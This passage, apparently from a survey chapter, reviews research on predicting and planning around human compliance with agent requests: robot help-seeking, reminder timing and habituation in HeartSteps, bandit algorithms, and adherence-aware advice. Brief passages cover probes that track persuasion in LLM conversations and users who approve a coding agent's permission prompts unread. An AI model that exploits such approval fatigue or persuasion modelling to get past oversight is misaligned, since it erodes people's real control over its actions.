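An agent can use records from earlier users to form its prior for how likely a new user is to comply. *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) reports how 140 people responded to 1,260 requests for help in a virtual office. Participants went from room to room fixing computers under time pressure, and a lost mail robot sometimes asked them to lead it to its destination. They helped 29% of the time.

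The resulting model combines a person's helpfulness, which the robot can't observe, with how busy they are and how often the robot has recently asked them for help. Helpfulness follows a bell curve across the population, which the robot uses as its prior for a stranger. The published parameters give the following chances of help when the robot has asked in two of the last five encounters. "More" and "less" helpful mean one standard deviation above and below the average.

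| Person | Free time | Just enough time to help | Barely time for own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less helpful | 8% | 2% | under 1% |
| Average | 49% | 20% | 4% |
| More helpful | 92% | 74% | 32% |

A refusal from someone in a rush hardly changes the robot's estimate of how helpful they are, because even helpful people usually refuse when rushed. The estimate changes much more when someone with free time refuses. The robot also learns more slowly than Bayes' rule would suggest, because Nanavati and colleagues added an allowance for behaviour that the model doesn't explain.

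The model predicted 78% of responses correctly for people it had not seen before, updating its estimate for each person as they answered. Accuracy was 70% using only the circumstances and 71% using only the person's own record. Predicting "no" every time was right 69% of the time, so these figures are less impressive than they look. The model was still useful for planning. In a second experiment, with 100 people, the robot that used the full model asked for help about eight times per session, compared with about ten for robots that used only the circumstances or only the person's record. It received at least as much help and about 40% fewer refusals. Nanavati and colleagues warn that a robot that seeks out helpful people could burden women more than men.

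Few designers can collect a thousand requests for each new task, but a language model can estimate the probabilities instead, as one does for MICoBot, the household robot described earlier. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models predict individuals. They created a "digital twin" of each person by giving a model that person's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked the person and the twin new questions. Across 164 outcomes in 19 preregistered studies, the twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those of the real people. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, the twins scored 0.748, twins built from just 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The demographic twins' correlation was only about 0.15, so the hundreds of extra answers did help somewhat in telling people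 apart.

Training a model specifically to predict people works better than using a general frontier model. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing and experimental data, as described in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. Chiron's average accuracy in predicting individuals across 29 domains was 0.504, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for frontier models. Most of those domains involve questionnaire answers or facts about the writer of a text, not actions such as taking a tablet. As with the door-in-the-face technique, what people say can differ from what they do, so a model that predicts answers well could still predict compliance poorly.

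During a conversation, an agent can also use what the person says. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) uses probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to estimate the chance of persuasion at each turn. The estimate dropped sharply when someone openly refused to donate to charity, while greetings carried little information. Predicting a refusal before making the request would be more useful to an agent. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) collects people's reports of their own beliefs during 255 conversations in which GPT-5 tried to persuade them. These reports reveal differences between people that surveys before and after a conversation miss, but they track beliefs, and someone can change their mind without acting on it.

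Given this evidence, a designer would do better to treat a language model's guess as a weak prior than as a final estimate. If the guess is 0.7 and the designer gives it the weight of four observations, the agent starts at Beta(2.8, 1.2). If the person then accepts two of six requests, the estimate falls to 4.8/10 = 0.48.

### The requests an agent never makes

An unlucky start can keep an agent silent, as can the designer's low guess described earlier. Suppose the woman would comply with 60% of reminders, and the agent starts at Beta(1,1) and sends a reminder only when its estimate is above 0.4. There is a 40% chance that she ignores the first reminder. The estimate then falls to 1/3, so the agent stops sending reminders and never learns that its estimate is too low. An agent that started at Beta(8,2) would stop only if she ignored ten reminders in a row, which would almost never happen.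 But it would also send ten reminders to someone who doesn't want them before it stopped.

The same process distorts the agent's records. Suppose many people like her each have a 60% chance of complying with any reminder. The agent sends everyone one reminder, and sends a second only to those who complied with the first. It then records a compliance rate of 0% for 40% of them, 50% for 24%, and 100% for 36%, which averages to 48%. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) shows that many standard bandit algorithms also produce averages that are biased downward. They keep trying an option that does well early by luck, so its average comes back down, but they try an unlucky option less, so its average tends to stay too low.

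The estimate can also be too high. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that the net bias can be positive if someone uses the results to decide when to stop and which option to report. A company that tests ten wordings of a reminder and stops when one looks excellent has probably picked one that did well partly by luck, and should expect a lower compliance rate afterwards than in the test.

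One remedy is for the agent to make some requests in order to learn. Nanavati and colleagues' robot does this when it asks a stranger for help, because the answer will improve its later decisions about that person. Another is to make some requests at random, as researchers do in micro-randomised trials, where chance determines whether a prompt is sent at each of many moments. Both remedies require the agent to interrupt people when its best guess is that it shouldn't.

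### What the request changed

Even an accurate compliance probability can be the wrong number to plan with because, unlike uplift, it doesn't subtract the chance that the person would have acted without being asked. For example, two people might need a reminder, where a timely dose adds 10 points and an interruption subtracts 1, as before.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the tablet if reminded | 80% | 40% |
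| Takes it without a reminder | 75% | 10% |
| Uplift | 5 points | 30 points |
| Value of reminding, from compliance | 0.80 × 10 − 1 = 7 | 0.40 × 10 − 1 = 3 |
| Value of reminding, from uplift | 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5 | 0.30 × 10 − 1 = 2 |

A hundred reminders to the first person produce only five extra doses, which aren't worth the interruptions, while a hundred to the second produce thirty. An agent that ranks people by how likely they are to comply would still put the first person at the top of its list and count its reminders as 80% successful.

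How much compliance differs from uplift depends on the task. Hardly anyone leads a lost robot to a room without being asked, so the two are nearly the same for Nanavati and colleagues' robot. They differ more when people already have their own reasons to act, as they do with taking medicine, exercising and voting.

Uplift is harder to estimate because, as *Learning to rank for uplift modeling* (2020) points out, nobody can observe it directly for an individual. The woman either gets a reminder tonight or she doesn't, so nobody can compare what she does in both cases. By the same sample-size formula as before, an agent that sent reminders on alternate evenings would need about 58 evenings to detect the second person's 30-point uplift, and about 2,200 evenings, or six years, to detect the first person's 5-point uplift.

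Researchers usually estimate uplift by comparing similar people who did and didn't get a request. *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) describes four groups: "sure things" act either way, "lost causes" never act, "persuadables" act only if asked, and "do-not-disturbs" act only if left alone. Only the persuadables are worth asking. A high compliance rate doesn't distinguish persuadables from sure things, because both groups act after a request.

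*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) tested which students to remind first, using data on more than 53,000 students at the City University of New York. Some were randomly chosen to receive texts and emails about renewing their financial aid. The reminders raised the share who filed on time from 37% to 43% in 2017, and from 38% to 50% in 2018. The best approach was to start with students who had a middling chance of filing without a reminder and leave the least likely until last. Targeting the least likely students first did very poorly.

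A simple model explains most of this pattern. Suppose a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of filing by 1.5. A student with a 50% chance of filing rises to 60%, but one with a 5% chance rises only to about 7%, and one with a 95% chance only to about 97%. Athey and colleagues tested a model of this kind, built on each student's predicted chance of filing without a reminder, as a way to choose whom to remind. They found that it worked better than a more flexible method that estimated the reminder's effect on each student directly, because the direct estimates were too noisy. They estimate that in 2017, reminding only the half chosen by their preferred rule would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

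## How does willingness change with timing, context and repeated requests?

The students in Athey and colleagues' study had one form to file, but a woman who is reminded to take a tablet every evening will get the same request hundreds of times. Her chance of responding can change within half an hour, or between the first week and the sixth. A designer therefore needs to know how well a prompt works at a given moment and how it affects her response to later prompts.

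### Randomising every prompt

An ordinary trial gives a reminder app to half the participants and compares the two groups at the end, which shows whether the app works overall but not when it should send a prompt. Klasnja et al. proposed the micro-randomised trial because theories of behaviour rarely specify that timing. In this design, the app randomly sends or withholds a prompt at each decision point. Everyone therefore has both prompted and unprompted moments, and comparing what people do after each gives the prompt's average uplift.

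HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages inactive adults to walk. Its first trial lasted six weeks and involved 44 adults, 37 of whom appear in the later analyses. The team chose five decision points a day, when the app could send a prompt (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021, *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*). Earlier data showed that employed people's step counts varied most around the morning commute, lunch, mid-afternoon, the evening commute and after dinner, so prompts could make the most difference at those times. Participants chose the exact times.

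At each decision point, the app suggested a walk of two to five minutes with probability 0.3, suggested a minute or two of stretching or other movement (an "anti-sedentary suggestion") with probability 0.3, and otherwise sent nothing. A wristband counted steps over the next 30 minutes. A window of five or fifteen minutes might have been too short for people to act, and an hour would have included so much unrelated walking that a brief response could be hard to detect.

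On average, a suggestion added 35 steps to the usual half-hour count of 253, an increase of 14% that narrowly missed the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Walking suggestions added 59 steps, or 24%. Anti-sedentary suggestions had no detectable effect.

The effects behind these averages declined steeply during the study. At the start, suggestions of both kinds combined increased steps by 66%, and walking suggestions alone more than doubled them. Qian and colleagues estimate that the overall effect had fallen to 16% by the middle of the six weeks. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports that the effect of walking suggestions was undetectable by day 29.

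The 16% comes from a model that assumes the effect falls by the same amount each day on a logarithmic scale. Extended to the last day, the model implies that a suggestion reduces steps by about 21%. This is probably a result of fitting a straight line to an effect that levelled off near zero, though it could be reactance.

The trial measured the effect of sending a suggestion, which is smaller than the effect of seeing one. In pilot tests, people missed about one suggestion a day because their phone was in a bag or coat pocket, so the team sent an average of three a day, hoping people would see two. If a third of the suggestions went unseen and had no effect, 35 extra steps per suggestion sent would mean about 52 per suggestion seen.

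The estimate also depends on the schedule. It compares one more prompt with one fewer for people who already get about three a day. Prompts sent three times a week might stay effective for longer. To compare whole schedules, researchers have to assign people to them at the outset. Qian and colleagues describe such a trial for BariFit, a programme for people who have had weight-loss surgery. Some participants got a step goal every day for 120 days, while others had a day off about once a week.

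Finally, a walk after a prompt may replace one the person would have taken later. The prompt would then seem successful by the half-hour count even if the daily total stayed the same.

### When people are receptive

Receptivity is how able and willing a person is to take in a prompt at a given moment. HeartSteps sent no prompt if the phone's sensors suggested that the person was driving, was already walking or had just finished an activity, and participants could switch suggestions off for up to eight hours. In the first trial, participants were available for a prompt at 6,137 of 7,629 decision points, or 80% (Yu and Qian, 2024, *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data*).

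Yu and Qian reanalysed the step counts minute by minute. People began to respond about ten minutes after a suggestion, and the effect faded by about forty minutes. An agent that counted five minutes of inactivity as a refusal would therefore misclassify many people who were about to comply.

A week into the study, both kinds of suggestion increased steps on weekdays but not at weekends. Both worked better when the person had been sitting still, which Yu and Qian defined as fewer than 56 steps in the previous half hour. Location made less difference. Suggestions had some effect when people were at home or at work, but mainly in the first quarter of the study.

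The minute-by-minute analysis also helps to explain why anti-sedentary suggestions seemed not to work. Their effect was larger than that of walking suggestions at first, but it was briefer and declined faster over the weeks, so a six-week average of half-hour counts could easily miss it. Yu and Qian suspect that people got used to these messages especially quickly, and propose varying the content more.

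The study randomized who got a prompt, but not where people were or what day it was. The weekday effect might reflect a more regular routine or, as Yu and Qian point out, suggestions that were better suited to weekdays. If the suggestions were the problem, a designer should write better weekend messages instead of sending none. The study also compared several contexts with only 37 people, so these patterns are better treated as hypotheses than as rules.

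Receptivity may also differ from person to person. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* (De La Torre, El Mistiri and colleagues, 2025) built a separate model for each of ten participants in a year-long HeartSteps trial in Southern California. The effects of temperature and feeling busy on walking varied between participants. For all ten, each additional message predicted between 13 and 26 more page views in the app that day.

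That seems to conflict with the decline in the first trial, but opening an app is a different behavior from going for a walk. The models also assume that relationships between variables are constant, so they could not have detected habituation. De La Torre and colleagues chose participants with relatively complete data, who were probably more tolerant of messages than most people.

When an agent asks people how busy they are, the question adds another interruption. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) simulates this problem using data from 42 HeartSteps participants. Asking every time was best if the questions did no harm. If they did, never asking was best in some settings, while in others, where the harm was small, a program that learned when to ask did better than either fixed rule.

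### Why asking less often can achieve more

A simple model shows how habituation can affect a reminder schedule. Suppose the woman has a 0.6 chance of complying with her first reminder. Each reminder multiplies that chance by 0.7, whether or not she complies, and each silent day closes half the gap to 0.6. If the agent reminds her on Monday, her chance of complying with a reminder on Tuesday would be 0.42. If it instead stays silent on Tuesday and Wednesday, her chance rises to 0.51 on Wednesday and 0.555 on Thursday.

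Over nine days, reminding her daily yields 0.6 + 0.42 + 0.294 + … = 1.92 expected acceptances, while reminding her every third day yields 0.6 + 0.555 + 0.547 = 1.70. The third-day schedule overtakes the daily one on the tenth day. After 27 days, the total is 4.98 for the third-day schedule and 2.00 for the daily one, which can never exceed 0.6/(1 − 0.7) = 2.

The table adds two more schedules. The last column shows the score, which is 10 points for each acceptance minus 1 for each reminder, as in the earlier examples. The score excludes tablets she would have taken anyway.

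| Schedule | Acceptances in 9 days | Acceptances in 27 days | Reminders in 27 days | Points in 27 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 1.92 | 2.00 | 27 | −7.0 |
| Every second day | 2.52 | 6.67 | 14 | 52.7 |
| Every third day | 1.70 | 4.98 | 9 | 40.8 |
| Whenever her chance exceeds 0.1 | 2.33 | 5.20 | 22 | 30.0 |

Over either period, reminding her every second day works better than reminding her daily or every third day, and a more flexible plan might work better still.

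The last schedule uses the threshold *C*/*B* from the first section, which is correct for a single request. An agent that follows it reminds her six days in a row, pauses for a day when her willingness drops below 0.1, and starts again as soon as it recovers to about 0.34. This schedule gets slightly more acceptances than the third-day schedule but needs more than twice as many reminders. Each reminder is worth sending if only that day counts, but the agent never accounts for how sending it makes the next day's reminder less effective.

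The same mistake can occur in testing. If a company compared daily reminders with reminders every third day in a nine-day pilot, it would choose the daily schedule, and the ranking would reverse a day later. HeartSteps would also have looked much more effective if its first trial had lasted only a week. A longer horizon isn't always better, though. If the tablets are a nine-day course of antibiotics, the agent has no reason to preserve her willingness for day 27.

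An agent that reminds her daily also can't discover its mistake from its own records. The records show her willingness falling, but not what happens after a day without a reminder. Random prompts avoid this problem because they leave gaps of different lengths.

### Counting recent prompts

The second version of HeartSteps used a learning algorithm that takes recent prompts into account. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, describe a "dosage" variable, which the algorithm updates at each of the five daily decision points:

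new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has sent a suggestion since the last decision point.

Someone who gets a suggestion at three out of five decision points settles at a dosage of about 12, which falls to about 2 after a week without suggestions. Liao and colleagues included this variable because, when the dosage was high in the first trial, suggestions seemed to have a smaller immediate effect and people also walked less later.

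The algorithm compares the estimated increase in steps from a suggestion made now, given the person's situation, with the estimated reduction in future steps that the suggestion would cause at the present dosage. An ordinary bandit would set that reduction to zero and favour a suggestion whenever the immediate effect looked positive, as the last schedule in the table does.

HeartSteps decides whether to send a suggestion by Thompson sampling, which picks each option with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best. If the algorithm estimates a 70% chance that the immediate benefit of a suggestion exceeds its future harm, it sends one with probability 0.7. Liao and colleagues kept this probability between 0.1 and 0.8, which lets the algorithm keep learning about both options and makes the data more useful to researchers afterwards.

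A suggestion's delayed negative effect is hard to estimate because step counts are noisy, and looking further ahead adds more noise. Liao and colleagues therefore used a simplified Markov decision process in which a suggestion affects the future only through the dosage. This makes learning faster, but the model can't represent a suggestion that starts a lasting habit or makes someone delete the app.

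Noise also makes it hard to tell whether an algorithm has adapted to someone. It may appear to have learned that a user responds best in the evening when the user just happened to have a few active evenings. *Did we personalize?* (2023) presents a resampling method for assessing this and applies it to the HeartSteps trial of the algorithm in 91 people with mildly raised blood pressure.

For the third version, Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026) plan to use attitudes to physical activity as the outcome, instead of the second version's measure of steps in the next half hour. According to their paper, *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, recent evidence suggests that whether people stay active depends more on how they feel about exercise than on short bouts of it. The team has also redesigned the walking suggestions to include something pleasant, hoping that people will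 be more receptive and come to like walking more.

In the worked example, the second version is designed to get the most acceptances from someone whose willingness always returns to 0.6, while the third is designed to raise the 0.6. The new goal is probably closer to what users want, but a wristband can't measure that baseline willingness. The app would have to ask people how they feel about exercise, adding to the burden that the dosage variable was meant to limit. Decentrialz's *ADAPT Micro-Randomized Trial*, a listing updated in September 2025, describes a three-month pilot that was recruiting 60 people to help optimise HeartSteps for patients with heart disease.

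### A hidden state for each message

HeartSteps counts all recent suggestions together. The ROGUE bandit instead tracks how tired a person is of each message. The name stands for "reducing or gaining unknown efficacy", and Mintz, Aswani and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, introduced it for problems such as choosing which motivational message to send. Unlike a standard bandit, a ROGUE bandit gives each option a hidden state *x*, which falls with use and recovers with rest. One version updates it as follows:

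*x*ₜ₊₁ = clip(*αx*ₜ + *b*(1 − *u*ₜ) − *k*).

Here *u*ₜ is 1 if the agent sends that message at time *t* and 0 otherwise. The number *α* determines how much of the old state carries over, *b* is the recovery from not using the message, and *k* is a constant downward pull. "Clip" keeps the result within fixed limits. The state then affects the chance of a response, for example through the S-shaped curve

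*p*ₜ = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*m* + *x*ₜ)),

where *m* is the message's lasting appeal.

Suppose *α* = 0.5, *b* = 1, *k* = 0.5 and *m* = 0. A fully rested message has *x* = 1, which gives a 73% chance of a response. After one use, *x* drops to 0 and the chance drops to 50%. After a second use in a row, *x* is −0.5 and the chance is 38%. One day of rest raises *x* to 0.25 and the chance to 56%.

The agent has to infer both *m* and *x* from people's responses. A standard bandit algorithm could stop sending a message when either is low, but only a low *m* means the message is not worth sending again. If *x* is low, the message may work again after a pause.

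Mintz and colleagues' algorithm, ROGUE-UCB, calculates the highest payoff that is still plausible for each message and sends the message for which that payoff is highest. They prove that its total shortfall, compared with an agent that knows the true parameters, grows only with the logarithm of time. In simulations based on data from a physical activity and weight-loss trial, ROGUE-UCB produced about 1,000 more steps a day than other algorithms.

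*Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) develops a version called ROGUE-TS that uses Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution over each message's lasting appeal and current state. At each step it draws one pair of values per message, sends the message with the highest predicted reward, and uses the response to update that message's distribution. It then moves every message's state forward in time, so the ones it didn't send recover.

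Li and colleagues tested ROGUE-TS on simulations built from two micro-randomised trials. In one trial, office workers could get a message every half hour telling them to stand up or walk. In simulation, ROGUE-TS reduced sitting by nearly one minute more per half hour than the next-best algorithm. Its advantage over the older ROGUE-UCB is less clear, because they also describe ROGUE-UCB as learning faster and performing close to ROGUE-TS throughout. They report that ROGUE-TS also did better than existing methods in the simulation based on the other trial, which concerned treatment for bipolar disorder.

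An algorithm that quickly settles on one message leaves researchers with little data about the others. Li and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability for every option, much as HeartSteps does, and calculated how high it must be for a trial to detect a real effect. In a simulated trial with 15 participants, only the versions with this minimum detected the effect more than 90% of the time. The minimum moderately reduced the average payoff.

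These results probably overstate how well ROGUE would work with people. Both teams tested the algorithms on simulated users who habituate and recover as ROGUE assumes. The parameters came from real trials, but the simulations can't show whether the equations describe people correctly.

ROGUE also doesn't solve the planning problem in the worked example. Both algorithms choose the message expected to earn the most points now, without accounting for how it makes later messages less effective. If the only choices were to remind the woman or do nothing, and doing nothing earned no points, they would tend to remind her every day. This would keep lowering her willingness, even though they predicted the decline accurately.

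When an agent has several messages, always sending the one most likely to work now can work well, because the agent switches from a message weakened by recent use to one that has recovered. Suppose the agent has two wordings of the reminder, and each separately follows the rules of the earlier example. If the agent always sends whichever wording is currently stronger, it will alternate between them and get about 12.9 acceptances in 27 days, compared with 6.67 from sending a single wording every second day.

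That gain disappears if the woman is tired of her phone buzzing, because new wording won't help. The HeartSteps dosage variable counts all suggestions together, which assumes this general kind of fatigue. Yu and Qian's finding that the two kinds of suggestion lost their effect at different rates gives some support for tracking them separately. Both kinds of fatigue probably play a part, and a designer could include both a state for each message and a shared dosage.

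### When repetition increases compliance

Repeated advice can also become more persuasive if people can see it works. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, had online participants run a virtual kitchen, assigning tasks to workers with different skills. An algorithm compared earlier players' moves with those of a trained neural network and produced a simple if-then tip. Some participants played three identical rounds. Others played two rounds and then four more after the chef left, so they had to abandon habits they had just formed.

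The tips improved performance compared with no tip or with tips from simpler methods. As participants gained experience, they came to understand why the tips mattered and found improvements that the tips didn't mention, rather than following them blindly.

A simple model shows how such experience could increase compliance. Suppose a player starts with a Beta(1,1) prior over how often the advice is good, and follows it with a probability equal to their current estimate. At first they follow it half the time. After three good tips, their estimate and their chance of following the advice both rise to 80%. If those three tips had been bad, both would have fallen to 20%.

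This kind of learning requires feedback. Players of a kitchen game see their results within minutes, but the woman can't feel her blood-pressure tablet preventing a stroke. If the only effect she notices is dizziness, taking it might even seem like bad advice. A reminder agent might help her judge the advice for herself by showing her blood-pressure readings over time, but not by just repeating the reminder.

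Repetition can also increase compliance because people stop paying attention. Qian and colleagues note that people can become so habituated to a prompt that they no longer notice it. When people overlook a reminder, they don't act on it, so compliance falls. But the easiest way to get past a permission request is often to click "approve", so the same inattention can make compliance rise.

For example, a coding agent might ask its user for permission before it runs each command. Suppose 2 of every 100 commands are harmful, and that when the user reads a request carefully, they approve every harmless command and catch 90% of the harmful ones. A user who reads every request approves 98.2 of every 100 commands on average, including 0.2 harmful ones. If the user gets into the habit of approving, reading only one request in five and approving the rest unread, the approval rate rises only slightly,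 to 99.6%. But the number of harmful commands approved rises to 1.64 per 100, about eight times as many.

An agent would be wrong to treat these approvals as evidence of trust, as would a company that counted them as human oversight. Asking less often about harmless commands might help people read the remaining requests more carefully, if the agent can reliably tell which commands are harmless.

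## How should an agent plan when people may ignore its advice?

A reminder agent has one request and only decides when to make it. An adviser also chooses what to recommend, and the best recommendation can depend on how often people follow it. Suppose a navigation app knows a shortcut with two unfamiliar turns. A driver who takes both saves five minutes, but one who takes the first and misses the second gets stuck in a one-way system. If drivers often miss turns, the app should recommend the main road.

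Professionals often ignore software's advice. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by about 6%. Overriding can also help. In the same experiment, it raised profits on products whose sales were still growing. Warehouse workers at Alibaba fitted some orders into smaller boxes than an algorithm recommended, because the algorithm lacked information about which items would fold or squash.

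### Advice that people half follow

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model this situation as a Markov decision process with two policies. The usual policy is what the person does without advice, and the recommended policy is what the adviser proposes. At each step the person follows the recommendation with probability θ, the adherence level, and otherwise does the usual thing. What actually happens is therefore a mixture:

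effective policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual policy.

The adviser looks for the recommendation that gives this mixture the highest reward. Standard methods look for the policy that would give the highest reward if everyone obeyed, and the two can differ.

Their main example has five states. They suggest that one could stand for a new treatment a doctor isn't used to prescribing, and the others can easily be given similar meanings. The doctor starts at State 1 and chooses a new drug (State 2) or an old one (State 3). A follow-up plan then leads to either lasting recovery (State 4) or no recovery (State 5). Recovery earns 1 point every period from then on, the new drug earns 0.1 for early relief, and nothing else earns points.

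| Decision | Usual policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Old drug | New drug |
| Follow-up for the new drug | No recovery | Recovery |
| Follow-up for the old drug | Recovery | No recovery |

With a discount factor of 0.5, points count half as much with each period that passes. Recovery is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 when it begins. It begins two periods after the start, so it is worth 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 at the start, and the usual policy returns 0.5. The new policy adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the early relief and returns 0.55.

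If the doctor follows each recommendation half the time, four cases are equally likely:

- The doctor follows both recommendations, which returns 0.55.
- The doctor prescribes the new drug but follows it up in the usual way, which returns 0.05.
- The doctor prescribes the old drug but follows it up in the new way, which returns 0.
- The doctor ignores both recommendations, which returns 0.5.

The average is 0.275, about half of what either policy earns on its own. For any adherence level, the same four cases give a return of

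0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95),

so the new policy is better than the usual one only if the doctor follows more than 95% of recommendations.

Part of this loss comes from the new policy's bad follow-up plan for the old drug. The plan doesn't matter at full adherence, because the policy never puts anyone on that drug, but at partial adherence some patients get it anyway and the plan harms them. If the adviser corrects the plan, the return becomes 0.5 + 0.5θ(θ − 0.9), and the break-even point falls to 90%.

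| Adherence level | Usual policy | New policy | Corrected new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.275 | 0.400 |
| 90% | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.500 |
| 95% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.524 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.550 |

The best advice is therefore to carry on as usual at adherence levels up to 90%, and to follow the corrected new policy at higher levels.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that ignoring partial adherence can do arbitrarily large damage. For any adherence level between 0 and 1, and any size of loss, they can construct a problem in which the policy that is best at full adherence does worse than the usual policy by at least that much. They move the discount factor towards 1, so that a failure to recover loses more and more points. At a discount factor of 0.99, the policy that is best at full adherence gains about 0.1 points over the usual policy if the doctor always follows it,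 but loses about 17.6 of the usual policy's 98 points if the doctor follows it 90% of the time.

That is a worst case, and the losses were much smaller in two more ordinary simulated problems. In one, about when to repair a machine, advice that didn't account for adherence earned up to 13% less than the best advice if the operator's habit was never to repair. In the other, about drug doses, the loss was up to 6.5% if the usual dose was always low, 1% if it was medium, and almost zero if it was high. The loss therefore depends on what people do when they ignore advice, as well as how often they ignore it.

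It also matters whether the same people ignore the advice each time. In the model, doctors decide afresh at every step whether to follow it, so a patient can get one policy's drug and the other's follow-up. If instead half of all doctors always followed the advice and the other half never did, no patient would get a mismatched treatment. The average return would be (0.55 + 0.5)/2 = 0.525, and the new policy would be worth recommending. Average adherence is 50% in both situations, so a designer who knows only the average can't tell whether the advice will help or do harm.

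### Finding the best advice

The best advice for a given θ is no harder to compute than an ordinary plan. The adviser models the consequences of each recommendation as θ times what happens if the person follows it, plus (1 − θ) times what happens if they act as usual, and then solves an ordinary Markov decision process. If the model is right, the resulting advice never does worse than the person's usual policy.

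If the adviser knows only a range for θ, it should plan for the lowest value in the range. For example, if a doctor's adherence is between 85% and 99%, the adviser should plan for 85% and tell the doctor to carry on as usual. Similarly, Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, found in simulation that an assistant's performance suffered most when it greatly overestimated how often the user would accept its suggestions.

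The adviser can ignore θ if no decision affects the others, as when a doctor makes one choice for each of several unrelated patients. Low adherence then reduces the benefit of good advice but doesn't change which advice is best.

### Telling obedience from habit

*A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos, 2023) describes an algorithm that estimates θ as it advises, by counting how often the person follows its advice. The paper proves that the algorithm converges on the best advice. But the algorithm needs to be given the person's usual policy in advance, and that policy has to be deterministic.

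Even then, counting can mislead because, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out, nobody can tell adherence from non-adherence when the recommended action is also the usual one. Suppose an adviser makes 100 recommendations, and 60 of them match what the person would have done anyway. If the person follows those 60 and 10 of the other 40, the recorded adherence rate is 70%. The planner needs the rate for the 40 recommendations that differed from what the person would have done, which is 25%.

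Dieckow and Murena's assistant jointly estimates how a person usually acts and how willing they are to accept suggestions. It starts with many hypotheses about the person. At each step, it samples a few of them and finds the best suggestion under each. It then picks a suggestion with probability proportional to the number of sampled hypotheses under which it is best, and updates its beliefs from the person's response.

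Suppose the assistant suggests going left. One hypothesis is that the user accepts 80% of suggestions and otherwise goes left 10% of the time. Another is that the user accepts only 10% and otherwise goes left 90% of the time. The chance of seeing the user go left is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 under the first and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 under the second, so the assistant learns very little from a left turn and would learn more by suggesting right.

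The paper's small example has a lower break-even point than the doctor example. The user can take a safe option worth 0.5, or a risky one that earns 1 if the next move is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. Without advice, the user takes the safe option, and would guess the next move at random after taking the risky one. An assistant that always suggests the best moves has an expected return of θ² + (1 − θ)/2, which is more than the safe option's 0.5 only if θ is above 0.5.

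When users in a simulated grid world accepted at most 30% of suggestions, the assistant did as well as one that knew the user's true characteristics, and much better than one that always suggested the best move. Dieckow and Murena describe the grid world as a toy and have not yet tested the assistant with people. Their method needs a reasonable guess at the form of the user's habits, although with a user who moved at random it did about as well as the simpler assistant.

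### Learning which advice works

The doctor's adviser knows what each drug does. An agent that has to learn this must also allow for the possibility that people who take a treatment differ from those who don't. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi, 2016) studies a bandit algorithm that recommends a treatment and then observes both what the patient took and how the patient fared.

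In one of their simulations, half the patients are rich and healthy and always take the treatment. The others are poorer and less healthy, and take it only if the agent recommends it. The treatment lowers everyone's chance of a good outcome, from 100% to 75% for the rich and from 50% to 25% for the poor. If the agent recommends it to a random half of patients, the share of good outcomes it calculates depends on how it sorts its records.

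| The agent sorts patients by | Treatment | No treatment |
|---|---|---|
| What it recommended | 50% | 62.5% |
| What they took | 58.3% | 50% |
| What they took, leaving out anyone who disobeyed | 50% | 50% |

Sorting patients by what they took makes a harmful treatment look helpful, because all the healthy patients took it. Leaving out patients who didn't follow the recommendation hides the harm. Of the three methods, only sorting by recommendation gives the right answer, and only it has a general guarantee.

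However, learning from outcomes sorted by recommendation can be slow. If a treatment helps everyone who takes it by 20 percentage points but only 30% of patients follow the agent's recommendation, recommending it appears to help by just 6 points. Detecting a difference that small takes about eleven times as many patients. Della Penna and colleagues therefore run three learners side by side, one for each way of sorting, and add a fourth that learns which of them to use. The combination keeps the guarantee because one of the three always sorts by recommendation.

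They tested this on simulated trials built from the records of 19,422 stroke patients. Per 10,000 patients, two versions of the combined method saved 8.9 and 9.2 more lives than random assignment, compared with 7.9 for the best method that ignored compliance. The margins of error overlap, so the advantage is uncertain. The simulation also assumed that patients who didn't comply had received the opposite treatment, but the records don't show whether they did.

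### Staying silent, or recommending second best

*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) lets the adviser say nothing. Each piece of advice carries a fixed penalty, so the adviser speaks only when it expects the benefit to be at least as large as the penalty. A user who finds a penalty hard to choose can instead limit the average amount of advice, for example to three pieces per game.

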